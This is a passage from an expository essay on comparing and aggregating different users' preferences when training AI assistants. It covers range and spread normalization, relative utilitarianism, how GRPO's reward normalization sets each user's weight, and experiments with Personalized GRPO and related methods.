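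The money measure also has no common unit in this case. At one combination of goods, the rates r₁, r₂ and r₃ at which any change raises the three households' money measures satisfy 6r₁ − 9r₂ + 4r₃ = 0. A common unit would have to raise all three at a rate of 1, but 6 − 9 + 4 is 1, not 0. So no objective change adds the same amount to all three measures, even though each is in dollars at the same prices.

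Caradonna and Raines's theory shows when a planner can consistently treat utilities as sharing a unit, but they say it makes no claim about how people actually feel. If two users have the same preferences but one feels every gain and loss twice as strongly, any common unit still gives them the same utility function apart from a constant, so the theory cannot represent the difference. When several units qualify, as dollars and minutes did, the planner needs further economic or moral reasons to choose between them. The theory also covers only outcomes that vary smoothly in at least two dimensions, which includes gambles over three or more responses but not individual pieces of text.

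### When a rough exchange rate is enough

A designer may not need to settle the unit exactly. Sen proposed in 1970 that we can often compare people's gains and losses approximately, and asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Suppose that on some provisional scale Nero gained 10 points and a million Romans lost 1 each. For the fire to produce a net gain, one of Nero's points would have to be worth more than 100,000 of theirs, which we can reject without knowing the true rate.

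As Pivato describes it, Sen's method allows a range of weights on people's utilities and ranks one option above another only when every set of weights in the range gives that ranking. In our example, the total gain from Y is 2 − 5k, so a developer who is confident that k exceeds 0.4 can reject Y, whether k is 0.5 or 50.

The developer can also drop the assumption that Ana and Ben share a scale. Let G be the total gains from Y on the provisional scales, and L the total losses. Suppose nobody's point is worth more than r times anyone else's. In the worst case for Y, every loser's point is worth r times every gainer's, so Y is certainly better if G is greater than rL. Likewise, Y is certainly worse if L is greater than rG. Here G is 2 and L is 5, so the developer can reject Y if every user's point is worth less than 2.5 times any other's.

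The rankings this method gives can't form a cycle, because each holds under every set of weights in the range. But the method leaves some pairs unranked. If the developer can say only that k is between 0.2 and 2, the total gain from Y could be anything from +1 to −8. Pivato cites Sen and the philosophers Bernard Williams and Isaac Levi for the view that a complete ranking may be impossible, or even inappropriate, when people's values conflict. The developer still has to release either X or Y, and so must narrow the range for k or choose on other grounds.

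## Putting every user on the same scale by normalization

A developer who cannot narrow the range for k can set everyone's scale by a formula instead. Normalization rescales each user's utilities, using only her own utilities, before the developer adds them up. Range normalization sets each user's worst output to 0 and her best to 1:

$$\frac{u_i(Y) - \text{worst}_i}{\text{best}_i - \text{worst}_i}$$

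Spread normalization subtracts the mean $m_i$ of her utilities for the n outputs and divides by their standard deviation $s_i$, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean:

$$\frac{u_i(Y) - m_i}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_Z \big(u_i(Z) - m_i\big)^2}$$

Range normalization makes the move from a user's worst output to her best count the same for every user. Spread normalization instead equalizes how much a typical departure from a user's average counts. If a user is indifferent among all the outputs, both formulas divide by zero, but the developer can leave her out because she would not affect the ranking.

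Multiplying Cara's utilities by ten also multiplies her range and standard deviation by ten, so her normalized utilities stay the same. The developer therefore needs cardinal information about each user, but no common unit. Subtracting a constant from a user's utilities changes every total by the same amount, so only the division affects the ranking. Normalizing is one way to choose the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Each user's weight is 1 divided by either her range or her standard deviation.

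### The choice of formula can change the winner

Suppose eleven users share one set of utilities for outputs a, b and c, and ten users share another:

| | a | b | c | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eleven | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Each of the ten | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.41 |
| **Total after range normalization** | 11 | 10 | 5 | | |
| **Total after spread normalization** | 3.3 | 4.5 | −7.8 | | |

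Every user's range is already 1, so range normalization changes nothing and a wins by 11 to 10. Spread normalization divides by the standard deviation, which is smaller for the ten users who prefer b because c lies halfway between their best and worst outputs. The gap between a and b becomes about 2.45 for each of them and 2.12 for each of the eleven who prefer a. These gaps total about 24.5 for b and 23.3 for a, so b wins.

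Adding an output d, worth −1 to each of the eleven users and 0 to each of the ten, doubles the range of values for each of the eleven and so halves their normalized gap between a and b. Under range normalization, b now beats a by 15.5 to 11, although nobody has changed their view of a or b and nobody prefers d to any other output.

D'Aspremont and Gevers report that Arrow criticized range normalization on these grounds. They think the criticism is weaker if the set of outputs includes the worst outcome each user can imagine, since nothing worse can be added. But the ranking of two ordinary responses would then depend on how bad that outcome is for each user, even though no developer would choose it. If it is worth −9 to everyone in the example, all the ranges are 10 and a still beats b. If it is worth −9 to the eleven and −4 to the ten, the gap between a and b counts 0.1 for each of the eleven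 and 0.2 for each of the ten, so b wins by 2 to 1.1.

Another option is to ignore outputs like d when finding each user's best and worst. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) proposes a measure that normalizes over the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative makes one person better off without making someone else worse off. Everyone prefers b to d, so d isn't on the frontier and adding it wouldn't change anyone's scale. But an added output that the ten like more than b would be on the frontier, and could still change how a and b compare.

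Spread normalization ranks b above a with or without d, but adding an exact copy of b reverses that ranking. The gap between a and b becomes about 2.31 for each of the eleven and 2.41 for each of the ten, so the total favors a by about 25.4 to 24.1. Range normalization is unaffected, because a copy cannot change anyone's best or worst score. A developer using spread normalization could give b and its copy half the usual weight each when calculating the mean and standard deviation, but would then have to decide which responses count as copies.

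### With two outputs, the normalized sum is a count

Suppose there are only two outputs, and a user values the one she prefers at p and the other at q. Range normalization turns these into 1 and 0. Spread normalization subtracts the mean, (p + q)/2, and divides by the standard deviation, which is (p − q)/2 because both utilities lie that far from the mean. This gives +1 and −1.

The gap is therefore 1 after range normalization and 2 after spread normalization, whatever p and q are. If G users prefer Y to X and L prefer X to Y, the total gain from Y is G − L in the first case and 2(G − L) in the second. Indifferent users add nothing. In both cases Y wins exactly when G is greater than L, as it does under pairwise counting.

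For Ana, Ben and Cara, normalizing over X and Y alone makes Y win by two to one, and Cara's loss of 5 counts no more than Ana's gain of 1. Adding a third output can change the winner. If the developer includes the option of having no assistant, worth 0 to all three, range normalization gives X a total of 2.47 and Y 2.44.

A developer who normalizes separately for each pair of outputs will therefore get the same cycles as pairwise counting, as Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The paper is mainly about how to weigh moral theories when one is unsure which is right, but the same mathematics applies to weighing people. They recommend normalizing once, over all the options a decision-maker might face. In the earlier cycle of X, Y and Z, range normalization over all three outputs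 gives totals of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.1, so Y ranks first and there is no cycle.

### The case for equal ranges

Economists call the sum of range-normalized utilities relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens showed that it is the only rule for ranking gambles that meets a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. They begin by arguing that Arrow's independence condition cannot be right if strength of preference matters, because we learn how strongly someone prefers X to Y by comparing both with other options.

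They replace independence with the condition that redundant outputs must not affect how the other outputs rank. An output is redundant if some gamble over the other outputs is exactly as good as it for every user. A copy of b is redundant, so the condition rules out spread normalization, which lets the copy change the ranking. The eleven users like d less than any gamble over a, b and c, so d is not redundant and may change the ranking.

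Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They start from Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the collective ranking a weighted sum of range-normalized utilities but lets the weights depend on everyone's preferences. They then ask how much probability a planner would move from Ana's best output to her worst in return for moving a small amount from Cara's worst to her best. Three conditions on this exchange rate make the weights equal:

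1. The rate between two users depends only on those two users' preferences. The planner can't, for example, give Cara extra weight because her tastes differ from everyone else's. Each user's weight can then depend only on her own preferences.
2. The rate stays the same if users change their minds only about redundant outputs. Börgers and Choo show that, with enough outputs, this makes each user's weight a constant. The planner can't give Cara less weight for having bad taste.
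3. The planner treats all users symmetrically, so the constants are equal.

The derivation requires at least three users and more than six times as many outputs as users, and it excludes some combinations of preferences. Börgers and Choo present it as a description of what a planner's choices would reveal. They do not argue that a planner ought to meet the conditions.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, do make a moral argument. They measure strength of preference by probability. Each of the ten users is indifferent between c and a coin flip between a and b, so each prefers b to c with strength one half. Suppose Ana prefers one gamble to another, Cara has the opposite preference with the same strength, and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark's impartiality condition requires the collective ranking to be indifferent too.

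Harsanyi's theorem then makes the weights equal in one step. If the strength is t and the weights are $w_{Ana}$ and $w_{Cara}$, indifference means that

$$w_{Ana}\,t - w_{Cara}\,t = 0$$

so the two weights are the same. The same argument works for every pair of users, provided that for each user there are two gambles between which only she has a preference. This excludes groups of users with identical preferences, like the eleven and the ten.

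The short proof depends mostly on the measure of strength. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they do not. Citing Robbins, they defend this as an ethical choice. Someone who rejects the assumption has no reason to call the condition impartial, because it may treat a large loss and a small gain as equal.

Relative utilitarianism violates independence, as the example with d shows. It also violates continuity, since users' preferences can change gradually while a collective preference persists and then abruptly vanishes. Börgers and Choo cite Graciela Chichilnisky's proof that no continuous rule for ranking gambles can both respect unanimous preferences and treat users symmetrically, so continuity is hard to preserve.

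### The case for equal spread

Sen objected in 1970 that setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1 is no fairer than other symmetric formulas, such as setting the worst to 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, describes a similar convention as standard in research on dividing items between people, where each person's utilities for all the items add up to 1.

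Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think we can choose between formulas by asking which gives everyone an equal say. Sen's alternative does badly on this test. It leaves utilities of 1, 0 and 0 unchanged but turns 1, 1 and 0 into 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The gap between best and worst therefore counts twice as much for a user who likes only one of the three outputs as for a user who dislikes only one, although their preferences are mirror images.

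Range normalization treats those two users alike, but it uses only each user's highest and lowest values. Suppose there are 100 outputs. Cara values half of them at 1 and half at 0. Ana values one at 50, one at −50, 49 at 1 and 49 at 0. After range normalization, the difference between a 1 and a 0 counts 100 times as much for Cara as for Ana, so Cara wins almost every disagreement about ordinary outputs. After spread normalization, it counts about 14 times as much for Cara.

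In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalization makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony on the first. Under this method, Sophie should therefore not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

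They also give two formal arguments for spread normalization. The first treats a user's utilities for n outputs as the coordinates of a point. If she were indifferent between all outputs, her coordinates would all be equal and she would have no influence. We can therefore measure her say by the distance from her point to the nearest point with equal coordinates. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest such point has her mean as every coordinate, and the distance is

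$$\sqrt{\sum_Z \big(u_i(Z) - m_i\big)^2} = \sqrt{n}\; s_i$$

Since n is the same for everyone, giving users equal distances means giving them equal standard deviations. In the example with three outputs, the distance is about 0.82 for each of the eleven users and 0.71 for each of the ten, so each of the ten needs a larger weight.

The result depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest difference in any single coordinate, the distance is half the range, and equal say leads to range normalization instead. Both groups in the example are then at a distance of 0.5. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice and don't think this argument alone establishes spread normalization.

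In their other argument for spread normalization, a user is given a tiny amount of extra weight, and nothing is known about the other users. The chance that this changes the choice between two outputs is proportional to the gap between them on her normalized scale. If the choice changes in her favour, her benefit equals the gap, so her expected benefit is proportional to the square of the gap. Averaged over all pairs of outputs, the squared gap is twice the variance of her scores. Giving everyone the same expected benefit therefore requires giving their scores the same variance, and so the same standard deviation, which requires spread normalization.

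If equal say means only an equal chance of changing the outcome, the average gap must instead be the same for every user, which gives a third formula. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it more natural to include the benefit in the definition of equal say. But that benefit is measured on the normalized scale, so the argument doesn't show that users gain equally in welfare. The argument also requires the outputs to be symmetric before we know anyone's preferences.

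Spread normalization also violates independence, and it violates the condition about redundant outputs. The developer must choose which outputs to include and how much weight each gets in the mean and standard deviation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting options by how likely the decision-maker initially thought she was to face them. A developer could similarly weight outputs by how often users would encounter them, but each user's influence would then depend on the developer's forecast.

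### Equal influence or equal stakes

Suppose the eleven users prefer a for its cheerful tone, while the ten need b to take their medicine correctly. In a common unit, the ten might value a, b and c at 0, 100 and 50. The plain sum favours b by 1,000 to 11. Range normalization turns the ten users' utilities back into 0, 1 and 0.5, so it again picks a.

Critics say normalization doesn't account for some people having more at stake than others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three replies a defender could make, one of which is that everyone's utilities really do have the same range, or spread. That is false in the medicine example, and Karni and Weymark also consider it implausible that range-normalized utilities would match an objective measure of everyone's well-being.

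A defender of normalization can instead grant that users' stakes differ but argue that fairness still requires giving them equal influence. Otherwise, one person with extremely strong preferences (a "utility monster") could override everyone else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a moral theory. That objection does not apply here, because users are people.

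The fairness argument is more convincing for some differences in range than for others. If correct instructions would help Cara and Ana equally, but Cara feels every success and disappointment more intensely, giving them equal influence has some appeal. But if Cara needs the instructions to avoid a serious illness and Ana is merely curious, equal influence seems to ignore Cara's greater need. Normalization cannot distinguish these cases because it removes differences in range regardless of their cause.

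Normalization can still be defended on the grounds that there is no fact about how different people's gains compare, and that it is an equitable way to decide without one. For a developer who accepts this, there is no fact that one user has more at stake than another, so normalization leaves nothing out. But even rough comparisons of the kind Pivato defends support the judgment that a medical emergency matters more than a preference about tone. The developer could then normalize first and give more weight to users with greater need. In the example, b wins under range normalization if each of the ten has more than 1.1 times the weight of each of the eleven, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate.

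How much users' stakes can vary also depends on whether the developer normalizes once or separately for each request, as some training algorithms do with rewards. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about how the assistant should answer both recipe and tax questions:

| | Gain from getting their way on recipes | Gain from getting their way on tax |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 |

If the developer range-normalizes each choice separately, every gain becomes 1 and both choices are tied. If the developer instead normalizes over whole policies and the gains add up, each user has a range of 10. Ben's 0.6 then exceeds Ana's 0.1 on recipes, and Ana's 0.9 exceeds Ben's 0.4 on tax. Each user gets their preferred option on the choice that matters more to them, and both have equal overall influence.

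Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalize across all choices partly for this reason, but they admit that this is harder in practice, because the developer has to know how the gain from a better recipe compares with everything else the assistant could do for Ben. Even normalizing over whole policies removes the difference between users if everything the assistant does matters ten times as much to Ana as to Ben.

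### Exaggerated answers

If users report their own utilities and the developer adds them up, a user can increase her influence by multiplying all her numbers by 1,000. Normalization cancels the multiplication, but users can still gain by misreporting how much they value one outcome relative to another.

With outputs a, b, c and d, range normalization picks b, which has a normalized value of 0.5 for each of the eleven. If the eleven claim that b and c are as bad as d, b's total falls from 15.5 to 10, and a wins with 11. Under spread normalization with only a, b and c, the eleven can instead falsely claim that c is halfway between a and b. This lowers their standard deviation and widens their normalized gap between a and b from 2.12 to 2.45. The ten have the same gap, so a wins because there are more people in the group of eleven.

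According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalization that respects unanimous preferences and avoids dictatorship can be manipulated by lying. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) connects relative utilitarianism with range voting, where voters give each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins. If every user exaggerates fully, giving each output either 0 or 1, each output's total is the number of users who gave it a 1.

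## Rescaling users' rewards during training

Some training algorithms divide rewards by their standard deviation to keep learning stable. If the rewards come from different users, this division also sets how much each user counts, as spread normalization does.

### How GRPO uses a reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used algorithm for training an assistant to score well on a reward. For each prompt, the assistant produces a group of G outputs, and each output i receives a reward $R_i$. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, write as

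$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G) + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely.

With two outputs, the size of the gap between their rewards disappears, as it does under spread normalization. The better output gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, unless the gap is so small that ε matters. (Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently and gives ±0.71, again whatever the gap.)

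Suppose a developer trains one assistant for Ana, Ben and Cara, samples X and Y for the same prompt, and calculates each user's advantages separately:

| | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Y's reward minus the mean | Y's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Cara | 9 | 4 | −2.5 | −1 |
| **Total** | 15 | 12 | −1.5 | +1 |

After the division, training favours Y by two users to one, as pairwise counting does. If the developer instead adds the three rewards before applying the formula, the totals are 15 and 12, and Y's advantage is −1. The order of the two steps therefore determines whether the developer counts beneficiaries or sums benefits.

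This order also matters when a single output has several rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for style. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Liu and colleagues that normalizes each reward separately before adding them. With two outputs, standard GRPO gives the better one an advantage of 1 whether it scores higher on both rewards or scores higher on one and ties on the other. Normalizing separately gives it 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. This gives the assistant a more detailed signal to learn from, but if the rewards belong to different users, the method also counts how many of them prefer the output.

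Sampling more outputs doesn't restore the size of the gap if a user's rewards take only two values, as when every output is either right or wrong. With three or more values, rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between one user's rewards. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 10 become about −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, while 0, 9 and 10 become about −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82.

### Only the division changes users' weights

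To see what each half of the formula does, suppose the assistant gives Y with probability q and otherwise gives X. A basic training step raises the log-probability of a sampled output in proportion to its reward. Averaged over many samples, the push towards Y is

$$q(1-q)\,\big[r(Y) - r(X)\big]$$

Subtracting the same fixed number from both rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged, so it doesn't change the average training update, though it can make individual updates less erratic.

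GRPO subtracts a mean calculated from the same samples. With G samples, this multiplies the average push by (G − 1)/G, which is 1/2 for two samples and 15/16 for sixteen. If the developer samples the same number of outputs for each user, the factor is the same for everyone and their relative weights don't change. GRPO also limits the size of each update and averages over an output's length, so the cancellation is only approximate.

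Dividing user i's rewards by their standard deviation $s_i$ multiplies that user's push by $1/s_i$. Suppose X and Y are equally likely, and the average pushes towards Y from Ana, Ben and Cara are proportional to +1, +1 and −5. The standard deviations of their rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so after division the pushes are proportional to +2, +2 and −2, and the total push switches from X to Y.

These weights also depend on the assistant. If it seldom produces outputs that Cara dislikes, her rewards vary little, and GRPO magnifies the differences that remain. Her weight can therefore change between prompts and during training, even if her preferences stay the same.

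### Stable learning and fair weights can conflict

Suppose Ana and Cara both value Y at 2 points more than X. Ana's rewards are exact, but Cara's contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the assistant produces X and Y equally often, Ana's rewards have an overall standard deviation of 1 and Cara's about 2.24. Dividing each user's rewards by their overall standard deviation leaves a true gap between X and Y of 2 for Ana and about 0.89 for Cara.

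Giving Cara's rewards less weight makes sense if the aim is to avoid learning from noise. Wang and colleagues say their method reduces the influence of noisier groups in this way. But Cara has as much at stake as Ana, so a developer who wants to weigh benefits has no reason to give her less than half of Ana's weight.

Removing such differences can also make a reward less accurate. Fan, Wu and colleagues studied rewards that average a model's scores on several written criteria in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). They found that equally weighted criteria still have unequal influence, because the model separates good responses from bad ones by more points on some criteria than on others. They used the correct labels to rescale the scores so that the average gap between good and bad responses was 1 on every criterion.

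In five of six tests, the rescaling lowered the share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly, for instance from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, even though the correct ranking counted every criterion equally. One reason is that dividing a criterion's scores by a small gap magnifies their noise. The same could happen with a user whose ratings barely distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

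### A separate reward history for each group

Wang and colleagues' Personalized GRPO replaces the mean and standard deviation of the current outputs with those of a preference group's past rewards. A preference group is a set of users whom the developer expects to want similar things. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt together with the preference group of the user it comes from.
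2. Sample several outputs from the assistant, which sees both the prompt and information about the user.
3. Calculate each output's reward for that user.
4. Update the group's running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ with the new rewards.
5. Set each output's advantage to $(R_i - \mu_p)/(\sigma_p + \epsilon)$, and update the assistant as in GRPO.

The method stores only three numbers for each group: the number of rewards so far, their mean, and a sum of squared differences used to compute the standard deviation. Early in training, when a group has few rewards, the method uses statistics from the current batch instead.

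Writing $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ for the mean and standard deviation of the current outputs' rewards, and ignoring ε, the new advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p} A_i + \frac{\mu_G - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Suppose a group's past rewards have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and two new outputs score 0.4 and 0.6. GRPO gives them −1 and +1. Personalized GRPO halves these and adds 1, giving 0.5 and 1.5, so both outputs become more likely because both scored above the group's past mean. The added 1 is the same for both outputs, so over many samples it has little effect on which one the assistant learns to prefer. The lasting change comes from dividing by the group's past standard deviation, which keeps a large reward gap on one prompt larger than a small gap on another.

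This changes the result for Ana and Ben, who disagreed about recipes and tax advice. Ana gains 1 from getting her way on recipes and 9 on tax, while Ben gains 6 and 4. With two outputs per prompt, GRPO gives them equal influence on each question, so both questions are tied. Suppose instead that each of them is treated as a preference group, that a user's reward is 0 when the other gets their way, and that all four cases are equally common. Ana's rewards then have a standard deviation of about 3.8 and Ben's about 2.6. Dividing their gains by these gives 0.26 for Ana and 2.31 for Ben on recipes, so Ben wins, and 2.38 for Ana and 1.54 for Ben on tax, so Ana wins. Normalizing once over whole policies gives the same result.

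Under Personalized GRPO, the assistant is told who is asking, so it could also learn to give both of them what they want. Their weights matter when the assistant cannot fully serve both, for example because improving its answers for one worsens them for the other.

The formula treats one standard deviation of past reward as the same amount of benefit for every group, so it removes any overall difference in how much the assistant matters to them. Wang and colleagues say the resulting updates can reflect outputs' "true value to their respective users", but the formula assumes this equivalence and provides no way to check it. Users within a group share one mean and standard deviation, so the method treats differences between their rewards as differences in benefit.

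A group's influence also depends on how many prompts it supplies. If one group supplies 90 percent of prompts and another supplies 10 percent, and their normalized gaps are equal, the first group contributes nine times as much to the total push as the second.

Wang and colleagues motivate their method with an example of three groups whose outputs pass a test 90, 10 and 50 percent of the time. Under GRPO, the average size of an advantage is about 0.6, 0.6 and 1, so the third group has the most influence. They say Personalized GRPO corrects this. But if a group's pass rate ρ is the same on every prompt, its reward history has a mean of ρ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, and Personalized GRPO also gives 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The two methods differ only when pass rates vary between prompts or change during training.

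### What the Personalized GRPO experiments measured

In their most detailed experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. They sorted the people into ten clusters by demographic details. The model receives a person's age group, gender, occupation and viewing history, and picks which of four films the person watched next. It gets a reward for the right film and a small extra reward for correct formatting.

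They compared Personalized GRPO with standard GRPO and with a version that normalizes each cluster separately within the current batch. They also included variational preference learning, a 2024 method by Poddar and colleagues that infers a hidden variable describing each user's preferences.

| Method | Correct predictions | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
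| Separate normalization within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| Personalized GRPO, one shared history | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| Personalized GRPO, random clusters | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

Of the first four methods, only Personalized GRPO had a statistically significant gain over GRPO (p = 0.009), although variational preference learning's gain in accuracy was close to significant (p = 0.054). Elsewhere the paper reports different accuracies for the same model with four choices, 65.8 percent for Personalized GRPO and 63.8 percent for GRPO, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

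The evidence that the method treats clusters more equally is weaker. Its gap is only about a point smaller than GRPO's, and a single shared history produced a smaller gap than ten separate ones. Wang and colleagues expect random clusters to behave like a single shared history, yet the gap was 18.4 points with random clusters and 10.1 with a single shared history, so a difference of one point could easily be chance. The gap also varied with the number of clusters, at 6.9 points with 20 clusters and 26.9 with 50.

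The film rewards also have the same scale for everyone, because a right answer earns the same amount whoever the user is. The experiment tests whether keeping a history for each cluster helps a model predict people's choices, but not whether the method weighs larger and smaller benefits correctly.

In the other experiments, models learn to write music reviews for seven invented personas, book reviews for given star ratings, and descriptions of the next song a listener will play. The rewards measure how closely the output resembles a reference text. With Qwen3-8B, Personalized GRPO raised a standard measure of word overlap from 0.608 to 0.627 for the music reviews, from 0.608 to 0.614 for the book reviews, and from 0.434 to 0.465 for the song descriptions. Two language model judges preferred its book reviews to GRPO's in 67 to 75 percent of comparisons, depending on the judge and instructions,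 and its song descriptions in 50 to 56 percent.

These results are reasonable evidence that the method helps models learn. Testing whether it weighs users fairly would require users who want different things from the same output and an independent measure of how much each user has at stake.

### When a pooled scale is a bias

Zhang and colleagues also keep a history for each user, in a method for training AI agents that use tools. They give each output one reward for general quality and another for how well it suits the user. The quality reward goes through the usual GRPO formula. For the personal reward, the method keeps a running mean $m_u$ and standard deviation $s_u$ for each user, and calculates

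$$\frac{R_i - \max(\mu_G,\; m_u - \gamma s_u)}{s_u + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu_G$ is now the mean personal reward of the current outputs, and γ is a constant that the developer chooses. A weighted sum of the two advantages then drives the training.

The baseline is usually the current mean, but it can't fall below a floor that depends on the user's past rewards. Suppose those rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and γ is 1. If two new outputs score 0.2 and 0.4, the baseline is 0.5 instead of 0.3, and both outputs become less likely. The running mean and standard deviation give more weight to recent rewards, whereas Personalized GRPO weights all past rewards equally, including those from before the assistant had learned much.

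Zhang and colleagues argue that standard GRPO is biased when users differ because it pools their rewards, which gives the wrong mean and standard deviation for each user. Suppose two outputs for Ana score 0.7 and 0.9, and two for Cara score 0.1 and 0.3. The pooled mean is 0.5 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.32, so Ana's worse output gets an advantage of +0.63 and Cara's better output gets −0.63.

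This can happen only if the developer puts different users' outputs in the same group. In Wang and colleagues' formula for standard GRPO, every output in a group is for the same prompt and the same user preference, so nothing is pooled across users.

When a developer pools rewards, using the wrong centre mostly adds noise, because subtracting the same number from both of Ana's rewards doesn't change how strongly training favours one of her outputs over the other on average. The scale matters more. Dividing everyone's rewards by the same pooled standard deviation preserves the users' relative weights in the original rewards. If those rewards share a common unit, a summing rule requires this, and dividing by each user's own standard deviation removes real differences in benefit. If the original scales are arbitrary, this reason for pooling doesn't apply, but neither method recovers the missing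 unit. Zhang and colleagues count a difference in scale as an error because they judge the result against an advantage on each user's own scale.

They tested the method on ETAPP, a set of tasks for personal assistants. Their full system, built on a four-billion-parameter model, had a judge score of 0.771. Replacing their training algorithm with GRPO lowered the score to 0.723. Keeping the separate quality and personal rewards but dropping the user histories gave 0.725, so most of the gain depends on the histories. In a separate test with 20 tasks, 15 experts also gave the method the highest average score of the four systems. These averages show that the histories help an agent adapt to users, but not how to compare one user's benefit with another's.

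### Where subtracting the mean does matter

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, is designed to raise the reward of the worst-off group. Like the minimum rule, it requires level comparability. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to each group's choices cannot provide this because it uses only differences between scores. The developer must therefore decide which outputs leave different groups equally well off.

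The size of the gaps between a group's fitted rewards also depends on how consistently its members choose. A user who answers less carefully gets smaller gaps, even if she cares just as much.

Subtracting each user's mean is one way to set the levels, but it can reverse the minimum rule's choice. In the original example, the rule picks Y. After the subtraction, the lowest figures are −0.5 under X and −2.5 under Y, so the rule picks X. The subtraction treats the three users as equally well off on average, although Cara started with far more than Ben.

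Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, combine standardized scores in a similar way when choosing among finished responses, without further training. Their scorers are reward models, not people. For each prompt, the method subtracts a scorer's mean over all the candidate responses and divides by its standard deviation. It then combines the scorers with a formula that gives extra weight to the lowest scores:

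$$-\frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-\gamma v_m}\right)$$

Here M is the number of scorers, $v_m$ is the value that scorer m gives a response, and γ sets how much the lowest values dominate. If Ana, Ben and Cara were the scorers and X and Y the only candidates, standardizing would give X a high score from Cara and low scores from Ana and Ben, and Y the reverse. Y would win for any positive γ, no matter how much Cara lost.

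Zou and colleagues tested this step with three reward models. Against a baseline that picks the response with the highest average reward, the best version of their method won 296 comparisons, tied 168 and lost 36. They used the same reward models to choose the responses and judge the results, so the test doesn't show whether standardizing the models' scores helps people.

When the method uses ratings from people, it applies a similar formula to their scores from 0 to 10 without rescaling each person's scores. With the setting Zou and colleagues use, a response rated 8, 8 and 0 scores about 1.1, far below a response rated 5 by all three people, although the first has the higher average. That ranking makes sense if the 0 means the response was useless to the third person, but not if she just grades more harshly than the other two.

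## What one reward model learns from everyone's choices

Most developers fit rewards to people's choices rather than their ratings. Choices don't show how large a benefit is, but the fitted scores for two responses still differ by a specific amount, perhaps half a point on one prompt and two points on another. The size of this gap depends on how consistently people choose one response over the other.

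### How inconsistent choices supply a unit

Suppose Cara misjudges each output by a random amount every time she compares two of them, and let τ measure the typical size of her errors. Under the usual assumption about how such errors are distributed, which Dong, Yu and Poupart set out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), her chance of choosing Y over X is

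$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(Y) - u(X))/\tau}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with r equal to u/τ, so a score is Cara's utility measured in units of her own typical error. If she chooses Y over X 73 percent of the time and Z over Y 88 percent of the time, the score gaps are one point and two points, so moving from Y to Z is worth twice as much to her as moving from X to Y. The model also predicts that she will choose Z over X 95 percent of the time, which the developer can check.

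Cara's choices reveal cardinal information without any question about gambles, but they don't reveal τ separately. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note that we can absorb such constants into the utilities. Someone who gains 1 from Y and has a τ of 0.5 chooses Y 88 percent of the time, and so does someone who gains 5 and has a τ of 2.5. Scoring both gains as two points is another normalization, and like just noticeable differences, it gives more weight to careful choosers. Dong and colleagues set τ to 1 for every annotator to simplify their analysis. If a developer does the same and treats the results as amounts of benefit, the common unit comes from that assumption.

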